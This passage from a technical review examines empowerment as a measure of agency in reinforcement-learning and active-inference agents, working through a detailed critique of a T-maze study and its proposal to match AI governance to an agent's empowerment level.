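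The number of skills also caps the empowerment estimate, as the number of actions did before, at 4.91 bits for 30 skills and 5.64 for 50. The estimate can easily reach this cap in continuous worlds. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, point out that if the world and the policy are both deterministic, skills count as fully distinct when their paths share no state after the start, even if the paths nearly touch. They therefore add a little noise to the actions so that skills with similar futures overlap.

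Garg and colleagues' estimator learns from recordings of other agents' behaviour. They compared it with four older methods adapted to such recordings, including two contrastive ones, a type that researchers have also used for language-model agents. All five learned from the same recordings of a simulated ant in a maze. The new estimator gave high values at the junctions and low ones in dead ends. One of the older methods gave its maximum value almost everywhere, and another had virtually no upper limit. Three of the older methods measure the effect of a single action instead of a skill, so the results aren't fully comparable. Still, according to one method the ant has full control of the whole maze, while according to another it has little control in the dead ends. There was no exact value to check the estimates against, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps by whether the high values were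 where one would expect them.

They also followed the estimate through single recordings. When an ant walked up to a ball, its estimated empowerment rose, then dropped sharply the moment the ant kicked the ball away. When a robot arm lifted a block, the value fell even though the task required the lift, because the gripper had to stay closed to hold the block.

### Learned causal structure

*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL), a method that gives the agent a better model of what affects what. The agent first learns a dense model, which uses every variable to predict every other. It then learns a causal mask, a table of ones and zeros that records which variables and actions affect which variables. Next, the agent explores by favouring actions for which empowerment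 is higher under the masked model than under the dense one, and it uses the resulting data to help correct the mask. Finally, it uses the models to learn a task, with an added reward for curiosity.

Cao and colleagues tested the learned masks in three simulated "chemical" worlds. They compared ECL with two earlier methods, CDL and REG, and in each comparison ECL used the same technique for finding causal links as the other method. The scores below are F1 scores, which equal 1 when the agent has found every true link and no false ones.

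| World | ECL against CDL | ECL against REG |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| Collider | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.94 |
| Full | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.85 |

The gains are largest in the full world, which has the most complex causal structure. A third method, GRADER, scored 0.98 there, slightly better than either version of ECL. ECL also earned more reward than its rivals on the tasks, but some of this advantage came from its curiosity reward, without which it did about as well as CDL in the chemical worlds.

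What these results show about empowerment is less clear. In practice, Cao and colleagues leave two entropy terms out of the objective. This leaves only the divergence between the two models' predictions, so the exploration policy is trained to choose actions on which the models disagree. They report the accuracy of the mask, the accuracy of predictions and the reward earned, but not the agent's empowerment. A more accurate mask should bring the agent's subjective empowerment closer to its objective empowerment, but it does not change the objective value.

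*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that empowerment could connect two accounts of how people learn cause and effect, one based on Bayesian inference and the other on reward. It also presents initial experiments with children and adults.

### A reward for training or a grade for the result

Nearly all of this work uses empowerment as a training reward. Gregor and colleagues also suggested using it to evaluate trained agents. They noted that researchers can compare models trained on fixed data by the probability each model assigns to the data, and they proposed empowerment as the corresponding measure for agents that learn without external rewards.

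When empowerment is used as a reward, the estimates only have to rank the states that one agent can reach in one world, so the agent still goes to the same place if every estimate is half a bit too low. Grading agents by empowerment requires estimates that are comparable between agents, and an error of half a bit in one agent's estimate could reverse their order.

Empowerment can also be a good reward even though it leaves out the agent's controller. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) calculated the empowerment of each cell in a grid world and trained agents to seek it before giving them a goal to reach. With REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, the pretrained agents needed less experience to learn the task than agents that started from scratch. With PPO, a more advanced algorithm, pretraining brought no clear improvement.

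A pre-trained REINFORCE agent will probably learn its task sooner than an untrained one placed in the same cell, yet both have the same empowerment. The experiment shows that seeking high-empowerment cells is good preparation for tasks in that world, but because empowerment here describes the cell an agent occupies, it is not a way to grade the agents themselves.

One could instead grade the agents by which states they visit or by how they use their options. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes policies that may learn to visit states where the capacity is high from those that may learn to come close to the capacity of their current state. Schneider and colleagues trained agents of both kinds. Both learned their tasks faster than agents without pre-training, and those that sought high-capacity states did best. But a high score on either measure would mainly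 show that the training had worked, since the agents had practised what the grade measures.

The reward may not be worth keeping until the end of training. Garg and colleagues gave agents a bonus for passing through states with high estimated empowerment. They based it on the highest estimate along the agent's path, because a bonus for each state could have kept the agent from leaving a high-empowerment one. The bonus improved learning on five combinations of task and recorded data and made little difference on the others. It worked better when they reduced it gradually to zero by the midpoint of training than when they held it constant.

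Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, directly tested empowerment as a way to grade agents, which none of the experiments above did. They recorded up to seven agents in three Atari games and in Minecraft, which gave 26 pairs of agent and game and 2.1 billion time steps. Some agents had trained on the game's score and some on curiosity, one acted at random and one did nothing. The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, then calculated the mutual information between an agent's actions and the next image, given the current one. This is the agent's one-step empowerment, called "effective" because it uses the actions the agent actually took.

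Empowerment's correlation with the game's score was 0.41. With only 26 pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.69, even if one treats the pairs as independent. Empowerment's correlation with similarity to human players, measured by the overlap between the images agents and humans had seen, was 0.66. Two other measures that need no reward had higher correlations with both score and human similarity. The higher of these were for the variety of images the agent had seen, at 0.54 with score and 0.89 with human similarity. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long-term planning, an agent trained on the score had high empowerment but scored poorly.

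Effective empowerment is only loosely related to performance, and neither a high score nor a resemblance to human players is the same as autonomy. Effective empowerment can even be higher for aimless behavior than for purposeful behavior. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to turn a reliable light switch on or off has 1 bit, while a footballer who always shoots at an open goal has 0 bits.

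Skill-based empowerment is a more promising way to grade agents because it counts only what an agent has learned to do. Gregor and colleagues remark that an option is no use to an agent that can't learn to carry it out. If two agents have the same body, starting state, number of skills and decoder accuracy, any difference in their empowerment must come from what they have learned. The comparison would measure their competence, but not whether they use their skills for their own ends or someone else's.

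## An active-inference agent in a T-maze: zero, intermediate and high agency

The agents in the last section stored what they had learned in the weights of a neural network, which are hard to interpret. An active-inference agent stores its beliefs and preferences as tables of probabilities, so we can look up what it expects each action to do and calculate its subjective empowerment exactly. Wilson and colleagues used such an agent in 2026 to argue that empowerment measures agency, and sorted their results into zero, intermediate and high agency.

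### Beliefs, preferences and expected free energy

Active inference, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, treats perception and action as forms of probabilistic inference. The agent has a generative model of the world's hidden states (those it cannot observe directly), how actions change them and what observations they produce. After each observation, it updates its beliefs about the hidden states using Bayes' rule or an approximation to it.

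The agent's preferences are also represented as probabilities. Instead of a reward for finding cheese, the designer gives it a distribution P(o) in which cheese is a likely observation and an electric shock an unlikely one. The agent then tries to make its observations match P(o), which describes what it prefers to observe rather than what it forecasts. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logarithms of these probabilities play the role of utility in decision theory.

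To choose an action, the agent calculates the expected free energy of each one and favours the lowest. For a single action a, with S for the hidden state and O for the next observation, it is

G(a) = −E[log₂ P(o)] − I(S; O | a)

The first term is the preference-seeking part, which is small when the action probably leads to observations that the agent prefers. The second is the information-seeking part, the expected information gain, which is the number of bits the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the observation. Either preferred observations or information gain can therefore make an action attractive.

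Da Costa and colleagues also describe expected free energy as the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. They give the example of a person who has lost his keys at night and avoids ambiguity by looking first under the streetlight, where he can tell whether the keys are there.

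### Information gain is a different quantity from empowerment

Expected information gain and empowerment are easy to confuse because both are built on mutual information. Information gain relates hidden states to observations and has a separate value for each action, while empowerment relates actions to observations and has one value for the whole set of actions. Reading a thermometer gives a person information about the temperature but no control over it, whereas flicking a familiar light switch gives control over the light but no new information.

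Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, describe active inference and empowerment in the same notation. The agent first predicts what will follow from each possible sequence of actions. One can calculate expected free energy, empowerment or several other measures from these predictions, and use any of them in the same procedure for choosing actions. Biehl and colleagues conclude that active inference could use other motives in place of expected free energy, so an agent that minimises expected free energy does not necessarily maximise empowerment.

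The two motives also cover different periods. In the version that Biehl and colleagues reconstruct, expected free energy rates a sequence of actions by the observations that come with it. Empowerment rates the sequence by what the agent could still do afterwards, so it requires predictions further ahead.

Kiefer (2025) sees a closer relationship between empowerment and active inference in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. When an agent has no preferences, minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising the mutual information between hidden states and observations. The agent's actions help determine the hidden states, so Kiefer argues that the agent in effect also maximises the mutual information between actions and observations. He cites an earlier claim by Friston and others that empowerment is a special case of active inference when every course of action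 is equally risky.

Kiefer's derivation appears to contain an error. He writes the mutual information between policy and observation as the entropy of the policy minus the entropy of the observation given the policy. The two terms describe different variables, so their difference isn't the mutual information. The error matters when several actions have the same effect, as they do in part of the maze that Wilson and colleagues used. Suppose an agent chooses equally often among three actions that all lead with certainty to the same observation. Kiefer's expression gives log₂ 3 − 0 = 1.585 bits, but the mutual information is 0.

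### The maze and the three criteria

A T-maze has a stem and two arms, and an animal or a simulated agent has to choose an arm. It is a standard exercise in active inference, and Heins uses it in *Active Inference Demo* to introduce pymdp, a Python library for building active-inference agents. Wilson and colleagues use a simplified version. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. A cue at the foot of the stem, an arrow, points towards the cheese.

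The agent has three actions: Left, Right and Cue. It has four observations: cheese, shock, an arrow to the left and an arrow to the right. Once the agent enters an arm, it is trapped and keeps observing whatever it found there, no matter what it does. It would be sensible to visit the cue first and then go to the cheese. But Wilson and colleagues let the agent plan only one step ahead, so it can't choose the cue as a means of getting cheese later and has to value the information for its own sake.

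The paper uses an active-inference agent because such an agent can meet the paper's three criteria of agency. Its actions are intentional because they rest on beliefs about hidden states and preferences over observations. They are rational because they minimise expected free energy under the agent's model, and explainable because anyone can inspect the tables behind them.

Some numbers show how the agent chooses. Suppose its preferences are 0.78 for cheese, 0.10 for each arrow and 0.02 for a shock (only for illustration). Entering an arm gives cheese or a shock with equal probability, so the preference part of its expected free energy is

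½ × 0.36 + ½ × 5.64 = 3.00 bits

The surprisal is −log₂ 0.10 = 3.32 bits for the cue and 3.00 bits for an arm, so an agent guided only by its preferences would gamble on an arm. Wilson and colleagues calculate an information gain of 1 bit for the cue and 0 bits for either arm. Subtracting the gain leaves 2.32 bits for the cue and 3.00 for an arm, so the agent goes to the cue. If the arrow there points left, the agent then goes left, because the surprisal is now 0.36 bits for the cheese, 3.32 for the arrow and 5.64 for the shock.

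### One bit, no bits, log₂ 3 bits

Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions by hand, to match the task. They then calculated its subjective potential empowerment, with a horizon of one step, in three situations:

| Situation | Left | Right | Cue | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | cheese or shock, ½ each | cheese or shock, ½ each | arrow left or arrow right, ½ each | 1 bit |
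| In an arm, after finding cheese | cheese | cheese | cheese | 0 bits |
| At the cue, after an arrow to the left | cheese | shock | arrow left | 1.585 bits |

The code is public, but the task is small enough to check by hand. At the start, let x be the probability that the agent goes to the cue. Whatever it does, two observations are then equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains once the action is known. Before the action is known there is that same bit, plus the uncertainty about whether the agent went to the cue at all, which is h(x). Hence

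I(A; O) = [h(x) + 1] − 1 = h(x)

This is highest at x = ½, where it equals 1 bit. It doesn't matter how the agent divides the other half between Left and Right, because their rows in the table are identical. The agent has three actions, but it can't tell Left from Right by their results, so it has only two distinguishable options. Wilson and colleagues call this intermediate agency.

The trap is the case of zero, or low, agency. The agent's observation there is certain before it acts, so empowerment is 0 bits whether that observation is cheese or a shock.

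After the cue, each of the three actions leads with certainty to a different observation, so the mutual information between action and observation equals the entropy of the observation. The agent maximises it by choosing each action a third of the time, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. This is the high-agency case, since no agent with three actions could score higher in one step.

These values also show that empowerment differs from information gain. When the agent is at the cue and can see the arrow, it has nothing left to find out, so the expected information gain of every action is 0, but empowerment is at its maximum.

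An agent that sought empowerment instead of minimising expected free energy would also go to the cue first, but it would do so because the cue gives it 1.585 bits of empowerment and either arm gives it none. At the second step, the active-inference agent goes to the cheese, but the empowerment-seeking agent would stay at the cue for ever and never eat, because the cheese is in an arm that traps it.

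### Whether exploring raises empowerment

Wilson and colleagues' main hypothesis is that exploration increases empowerment. They define exploration as an action that reduces the agent's uncertainty about hidden states or about the parameters of its model. They reason that the better an agent understands its surroundings, the more control it has over them. If so, the agent doesn't need empowerment as a separate goal, because minimising free energy will also produce it.

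The visit to the cue fits the hypothesis, since it brings 1 bit of information and raises empowerment by 0.585 bits. But in any particular maze, the cheese is already in one of the arms before the agent moves. An agent that knew which arm would have 1.585 bits of empowerment at the start, since Left, Right and Cue would each have one certain result. Seeing the arrow lets the agent choose its outcome knowingly but gives it no new actions. Similarly, in the first section's example of two rooms with levers, an agent lost its empowerment because it didn't know which room it was in.

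It also affects the claim that subjective and objective empowerment are equal here because the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. They are equal if the random placement of the cheese is treated as part of the actions' effects. If the cheese's position is treated as part of the state, objective empowerment is 1.585 bits both at the start and at the cue, and only subjective empowerment rises.

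Salge and colleagues showed that knowing more about the state never lowers empowerment on average. This result compares agents in the same situation with different amounts of knowledge. Exploring can also change the situation, and then the result no longer guarantees that empowerment won't fall.

For example, an agent that enters the left arm of the maze and finds cheese learns where the cheese is as surely as if it had seen the arrow. It gains the same 1 bit of information, but its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. This appears to be a counterexample to the hypothesis that the maze was meant to demonstrate.

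Wilson and colleagues avoid the counterexample through their choice of hidden states. In their model, Left and Right lead to a single hidden state that produces cheese or a shock like the toss of a coin. With only one state there is nothing to learn, so the information gain is 0. The cue leads to one of two hidden states, and the arrow shows which one. This model seems inconsistent with their description of the trap, in which the first observation repeats forever. A coin-toss state would produce cheese at some moments and a shock at others. For the first observation to repeat, some hidden state has to record whether it was cheese or a shock, and finding the cheese reveals that state.

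The choice also affects what the agent does. Suppose the model's hidden state is the position of the cheese, which is the natural way to describe the task. Each of the three actions then yields 1 bit of information, so the information-seeking part no longer favours the cue. With the preferences used above, entering an arm has an expected free energy of 2.00 bits and visiting the cue 2.32, so the agent would gamble on an arm. If it could plan two steps and use what it learned, it would go to the cue first, because cue and then cheese totals 2.68 bits, compared with 5.00 for being stuck in an arm. The one-step agent therefore visits the cue first only because of a modelling choice that makes the arms look uninformative.

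Agents can learn a lot while controlling little outside mazes too. *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft from 2026, proves that worlds exist in which an agent has no empowerment and still identifies a hidden variable of any number of bits. This counts against a further claim of Wilson and colleagues, that an agent needs empowerment to gain information at all. A passenger strapped into a seat, for example, can learn a good deal by looking out of the window, although he can't choose what he learns. The draft also proves that an agent in other worlds can have arbitrarily high empowerment and learn nothing about what is hidden, just as a robot that controls a light switch may never find out whether the door is latched.

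The draft also shows that planning one step ahead by expected free energy can fail when the agent must do something uninformative, such as opening a shutter, before it can look. If the cue in the T-maze were two steps away, the one-step agent would assign no value to walking towards it.

A more elaborate experiment found some similarity between the two motives. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated agents on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. A source could be full or empty, and an agent could tell which only by standing on it. Every step used one unit of energy, and an agent with none left could not move. The active-inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. Both it and an empowerment-seeking agent tended to stay around one food source, while a third kind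 of agent, which sought the greatest variety of future paths, travelled between the two.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that the area around a source offers both more information and more control. Because the same place satisfies both motives in this layout, the agents' similar behaviour can't show that gaining information is what increases control. Showing that would require a world where the informative places and the controllable places are separate, as they are in the arms of the T-maze.

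So the hypothesis needs the condition that the agent can learn without giving up options. Exploring then raises empowerment, or at least doesn't lower it on average. Visiting the cue meets this condition, but entering an arm doesn't.

### Three moments in the life of one agent

The three levels of agency in Wilson and colleagues' paper all come from a single agent, whose beliefs about what each action does are fixed at the outset and whose preferences never change. Its empowerment is 1 bit before it has moved, 1.585 bits after it has gone to the cue, and 0 bits if it has gone into an arm. The value depends on where the agent is and what it has just observed. The abstract, however, calls the three levels "phenotypes" that empowerment distinguishes "through structural manipulations of the generative model", which suggests several agents with different models.

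In biology, a phenotype is a set of observable traits of an organism. Computational psychiatry borrowed the word for the model parameters that best account for a person's behaviour, such as how strongly he avoids losses. In both uses, a phenotype describes the individual and doesn't change just because the individual enters a confined space. In active inference, the obvious place to look for differences in phenotype is the agent's model of what will happen and its model of what it prefers. Da Costa and colleagues specify an agent by these two models and hold that they make all differences in behaviour explicit. By that standard, the three situations in the maze share one phenotype.

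In the grid worlds, one agent's empowerment changed with its position. This is expected, because empowerment is not a property of the policy, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes. In the T-maze, empowerment also changes with what the agent knows, because the cue raises subjective empowerment without improving the agent's physical position.

The successful agent's agency starts at 1 bit, rises to 1.585 bits at the cue, and falls to 0 when it reaches the cheese, because it is then trapped. An impatient agent that runs straight into an arm goes from 1 bit to 0. If both found cheese in the same arm, no later measurement could distinguish the agent that checked the cue from the one that guessed.

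The label at the start also depends on the horizon. If the analyst counts two steps instead of one and lets the second action depend on what the agent saw after the first, the agent can choose among three distinguishable results from the start: certain cheese, a certain shock, or ending at the arrow. Its closed-loop empowerment at a horizon of two steps is therefore log₂ 3, the same as after the cue. This changes its label from intermediate to high agency, even though its beliefs and position are the same.

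The agent meets the three criteria of intentionality, rationality and explainability equally well at the start, at the cue and in the arm. In each place it has beliefs and preferences, selects its action by the same rule and leaves the same record of how it did so. In the arm all actions have equal expected free energy, so it has no reason to prefer one, but this indifference also follows from its model and is easy to explain. Empowerment, however, varies from its minimum to its maximum across the three places, so the maze gives no evidence that it measures how well an agent meets the criteria.

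Wilson and colleagues mention agents that would be different in the required sense. One that liked to see the same observation twice in a row, or one that drew wrong inferences, would enter an arm first and lose its empowerment. They describe these agents in a sentence and don't calculate anything for them. They also consider actual empowerment, which takes preferences into account. A cheese-loving agent does best in the maze, but it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese, so it would have 0 bits of actual empowerment throughout and therefore no agency on this measure.

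Grading each agent on its average empowerment along its own path could partly rescue the idea. Over the first two moments, the agent that visits the cue averages (1 + 1.585)/2 = 1.29 bits and the impatient one 0.5 bits. This difference comes from the agents, because they started in the same place with the same body and chose differently. But both then stay in a trap, so their averages keep falling, and over ten moments they are only 0.26 and 0.10 bits. An agent that went to the cue and never left would average 1.53 bits over the same ten moments, so it would rank far above the agent that gets the cheese every time, despite never getting any itself.

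### Governance by level of empowerment

Wilson and colleagues use the three levels to argue that, as an AI agent's empowerment rises, governance should shift from controlling it from outside to influencing it from within. An agent with zero agency, they write, responds only to external, structural controls such as physical constraints. An intermediate-agency agent responds to direct extrinsic controls and to the shaping of its preferences. A high-agency agent requires what they call internalist governance, meaning social and normative input, or changes to its preferences, that engage the agent's own model.

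If the levels of agency describe moments in one agent's run rather than different agents, the advice to match oversight to the level is hard to follow. The same agent would need one kind of oversight at the start, another at the cue and a third in the arm, all within two moves. Most regulators would want to choose the oversight for a system before it is deployed, based on a property that doesn't change as it runs.

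The controls also don't work as they should under the scheme. Physical constraints work very well on the agent at the cue, because with a wall across the entrance to the right arm it can't produce a shock, whatever it believes or prefers. If walking into the wall returns it to the cue, its empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 1, which would put it in the intermediate class. In the arm, where only physical control is supposed to work, a wall makes no difference to what the agent observes. Changing its preferences there would also have no immediate effect, but it would change the agent's behaviour once someone put it back at the start.

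The upper threshold also causes problems. Wilson and colleagues reserve high agency for agents with maximum empowerment, which in the maze is set by the number of actions. A simple timer that can turn a lamp on or off and detect whether it is lit has 1 bit of empowerment, the most it can have, so under their rule it would count as highly agentic and suited to normative persuasion. A robot with a hundred distinguishable actions would drop to the intermediate class if a fault made one action have the same effect as another, because its empowerment would be log₂ 99 ≈ 6.63 bits, just below the maximum of 6.64.

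There may be good reasons to govern capable AI systems by shaping their preferences as well as by restricting what they can do, and Wilson and colleagues are more broadly concerned with systems that set their own goals and act without direct human control. But the agent in the maze does not set its own goals. Its designers gave it a preference for cheese, which is the same whether its empowerment is 0 or 1.585 bits.

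## The same T-maze with altered beliefs, preferences and observations

Wilson and colleagues took all three of their values from a single agent, so they never compared agents with different models. The maze is small enough that we can make this comparison by hand, changing one part of the model at a time and recalculating empowerment.

The values given here for the maze are new calculations from their description, except for their three values for the original maze and two remarks credited to them below.

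### A less reliable cue

In the original maze the arrow always points to the cheese. Suppose instead that it does so with probability q, and that the agent knows this. After an arrow to the left, going left gives cheese with probability q and a shock with probability 1 − q, and going right swaps these probabilities. Staying at the cue still shows the same arrow.

The agent now has two channels. In the arms, the input is the choice between Left and Right, and the output is cheese or a shock. At the cue, the only action has only one result. The agent uses exactly one channel on each move, so together they form a sum of channels as *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017) defines it. Shannon introduced this operation.

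Let w be the probability that the agent enters an arm. The observation always reveals whether it did, which is worth h(w) bits. If it did, the cheese or shock carries at most 1 − h(q) further bits about which arm it chose. Staying at the cue adds nothing further. Hence

I(A; O) = h(w) + w [1 − h(q)]

This is highest when w/(1 − w) = 2^(1 − h(q)), which gives

Empowerment = log₂(1 + 2^(1 − h(q)))

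The formula is a case of a general rule for sums of channels. Raising 2 to the power of each channel's capacity gives a number of options, and the combined capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the total. Even a channel with zero capacity adds one option. *On the Additivity of Optimal Rates for Independent Zero-Error Source and Channel* (2024) points out that the output shows which channel the sender used, so never using the zero-capacity channel wastes a possible signal.

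| Reliability of the cue, q | Information about the cheese | Empowerment at the cue | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.19 bits | 1.10 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 1.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1.585 bits | 0.585 bits |

With a useless cue, the agent's empowerment stays at 1 bit. More informative cues raise it, but by only a little more than half the information they provide, because knowing where the cheese is matters only for actions that lead into an arm. A cue that is always wrong raises empowerment as much as one that is always right, since the agent can enter the opposite arm.

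So empowerment changes smoothly with the quality of the agent's information, but the labels change abruptly. If the arrow failed once in a thousand visits, the agent would have 1.577 bits of empowerment at the cue, slightly below the maximum, and would fall into the intermediate class.

Expected information gain behaves differently if we keep Wilson and colleagues' hidden states. In their model, the arrow shows which of two cue states the agent is in, so seeing it yields an expected gain of 1 bit even if the arrow is right only 51 per cent of the time. The agent would still go to the cue, though its empowerment would rise by less than a thousandth of a bit.

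### Certain and wrong

Suppose an agent at the start is certain that the cheese is on the left, although it has received no information and the cheese is actually on the right. It expects cheese from Left, a shock from Right and an arrow to the left from Cue. These three results are distinct, so its subjective empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. An agent that correctly regards the two positions as equally likely has 1 bit. By the labels, the deluded agent therefore has high agency, while the accurate one has intermediate agency.

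The deluded agent also has no reason to check the arrow, because it expects to learn nothing from it. With the preferences used for the original maze, it therefore goes left and gets a shock.

Its objective empowerment in this maze is also 1.585 bits, because the true results of the three actions are also distinct. The subjective and objective values agree exactly even though the agent is wrong about every action. Wilson and colleagues are right that accurate beliefs make the two values match, but a match doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate. Capacity depends on how many results the agent can tell apart, and relabelling the results doesn't change it.

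Empowerment does not reveal other errors either. A pessimist who is convinced that both arms give a shock expects two distinguishable results, a shock and an arrow, so the pessimist's empowerment is 1 bit, the same as the accurate newcomer's.

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, distinguishes an agent that only lacks information about the current state from one that misestimates the effects of its actions. The T-maze paper fixes the agent's beliefs at the true probabilities, so its agent never misestimates those effects.

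The decoder bound from reinforcement learning could penalise false confidence, because it tests an agent's beliefs against results by scoring how well the agent can infer its own action from what followed. An agent that has seen no arrow and is 90 per cent sure the cheese is on the left has a subjective empowerment of 1.29 bits. If it chooses actions with the probabilities that give this value and interprets the results by its own beliefs, the bound is 1.48 bits when the cheese is on the left and −0.40 bits when it is on the right.

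An agent whose hunches are right 90% of the time averages 1.29 bits, as it believed. If its hunches are no better than chance, the average falls to 0.54 bits, well below the 1 bit of an agent that recognizes its own ignorance. For an agent that is completely certain and wrong, the bound has no lower limit. This seems a fairer way to grade beliefs, but it requires knowing the true results, which may not be possible outside small simulations.

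### The cheese is already in place

The cheese is already in one arm before the agent moves, so objective empowerment in any particular maze is 1.585 bits from the start. Visiting the cue changes only what the agent knows.

The choice between the two arms gives 0 bits of empowerment to an agent that doesn't know the state and 1 bit to one that does, as with the two rooms with levers in the first section and a logic gate that Capdepuy uses to make the same point. The cue adds one more option in both cases, so by the rule for sums, empowerment is log₂(2⁰ + 1) = 1 bit for the agent that doesn't know the state and log₂(2¹ + 1) = 1.585 bits for the one that does.

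The increase doesn't show that the agent has gained the ability to pick the cheese, because the calculation doesn't require that ability. At the cue, the mutual information is highest when each action has probability one third, whichever way the arrow points. An agent that moved at random and learned only afterwards where the cheese had been could work out its action from the result just as well, and the mutual information given that knowledge would again be 1.585 bits.

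Capdepuy calls this part of the gain passive, since the agent doesn't have to act on its context, which is whatever it knows before it acts. He proves that the gain is at least the information that the action and the context share once the result is known, under the action probabilities that were best without the context. At the start of the maze, one such set of probabilities is one half for Cue and one quarter for each arm. If the agent keeps these and learns where the cheese is, the mutual information rises from 1 to 1.5 bits. Changing the probabilities to one third each adds the remaining 0.085 bits.

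Being able to explain exactly which of your choices produced a shock is worth something, but few people would call it control. Empowerment doesn't distinguish this ability from control. In the maze the two go together because the arrow arrives before the choice.

### Cheese-seekers, shock-seekers and random movers

Preferences are the simplest part of the model to alter, and altering them does not change potential empowerment. Suppose three agents are at the cue and have seen an arrow pointing left. One seeks cheese, another seeks shocks, and the third ignores its preferences and picks actions at random. If they have the same beliefs about what each action does, all three have a potential empowerment of 1.585 bits.

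The preferences can still affect where an agent ends up. The cheese-seeker and the shock-seeker both visit the cue first, since the calculation is the same for both with the two arms' values swapped, so each has 1 bit of empowerment before its first move and 1.585 bits after it. The random mover reaches the cue on its first move only a third of the time, so it averages 0.53 bits after that move. But an agent placed at the cue would have 1.585 bits whatever its preferences.

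Actual empowerment depends on preferences, but Wilson and colleagues say only that an ideal cheese-seeker always has 0 bits of it. For less-than-ideal agents, one can calculate effective empowerment from the probabilities of the actions they actually take. With the illustrative preferences from the original maze (0.78 for cheese, 0.10 for each arrow and 0.02 for a shock), an agent at the cue could choose each action with a probability proportional to its preference for the result. A choosier agent could make the probabilities proportional to the squares of the preferences instead.

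| How the agent chooses at the cue | Chance of getting the cheese | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33% | 1.585 bits |
| In proportion to its preferences | 87% | 0.65 bits |
| In proportion to their squares | 98% | 0.13 bits |
| Always the preferred result | 100% | 0 bits |

Effective empowerment falls as the agent gets better at getting what it wants, and it is highest for the random mover. A shock-seeker with the corresponding preferences would produce the same values. Potential empowerment therefore ranks all these agents as equal, while effective empowerment ranks them in the opposite order to the one that a definition based on beliefs and desires suggests.

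Measuring how much information an agent's preferences share with its results does separate them. Suppose a researcher sets the agent's preference at the cue to cheese, shock or arrow, each with probability one third, and records what it gets. An agent that always obtains what it prefers produces a different result for each preference, so preference and result share log₂ 3 bits. A random mover's results share no information with its preferences. This measures whether the agent's desires govern what happens to it, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues mean by intentional action. It doesn't show that the desires are the agent's own, and in this test they are not, because the researcher sets them.

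### Which observations count

Wilson and colleagues' experiment builds on Heins's pymdp library, whose standard T-maze has richer observations. The agent perceives its position (centre, left, right or cue), its reward (none, cheese or shock) and a context signal (left or right), which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. According to Wilson and colleagues, each action leads to its own set of combinations, so the agent can always tell from the observation which action it took, and its empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. They designed the simplified maze partly to avoid this.

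In the standard maze, visiting the cue does not increase empowerment, and the main hypothesis appears to fail. Perceiving its own position lets the agent distinguish being shocked on the left from being shocked on the right, but gives it no control over the cheese.

Counting fewer observations changes the values again:

| Observations counted | At the start | At the cue |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 combinations | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |
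| Cheese, shock and the two arrows | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
| Cheese, shock or neither | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
| Cheese or no cheese | 0.322 bits | 1 bit |

The first row assumes the three actions of the simplified maze. The first value in the last row is the same as for the half-working button, because entering an arm produces cheese half the time and going to the cue never does. The agent, its beliefs and its policy are the same in every row, so someone could choose the observations to show either that exploring leaves empowerment unchanged or that exploring triples it.

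Adding trivial actions has a similar effect. If the agent in the simplified maze gets two more actions, each of which only lights its own lamp, it has five actions with five distinct results at the cue, and its empowerment there rises from log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits to log₂ 5 = 2.322 bits. At the start it has four distinguishable options, which gives it 2 bits. So an agent that has the lamps but doesn't know where the cheese is scores higher than an agent that knows exactly but has no lamps. If the lamp actions also worked inside an arm, the trapped agent would have 1.585 bits, the same value that was labelled high agency at the cue.

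As a fix, Wilson and colleagues propose calculating empowerment or information gain only for the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. In the standard maze, that leaves only the reward. They hope exploration would then concentrate on things the agent wants to obtain or avoid.

The repair deals with the lamps as described. If the lamps belong to a separate kind of observation about which the agent has no preferences, lighting either one gives the reward reading "none", as staying at the cue does. The five actions then have only three distinct results, and the values return to 1 bit at the start and 1.585 bits at the cue. The repair also leaves out the agent's position, so the hypothesis can be tested in the standard maze after all.

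The proposal works less well if the agent has even a faint preference for one lamp over the other, because lamp observations then count in full. The agent's empowerment at the cue rises to 2.322 bits. A preference too weak to influence any choice would therefore add 0.737 bits, more than the whole gain from reading the arrow. Observations could perhaps be weighted by how much they matter to the agent, but the proposal includes no method for doing so.

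The result also depends on how the designer groups the observations into variables. In the simplified maze, cheese, shock and arrows are all values of one variable. If the lamps were also values of that variable, the agent would have preferences over it, so the repair would exclude nothing.

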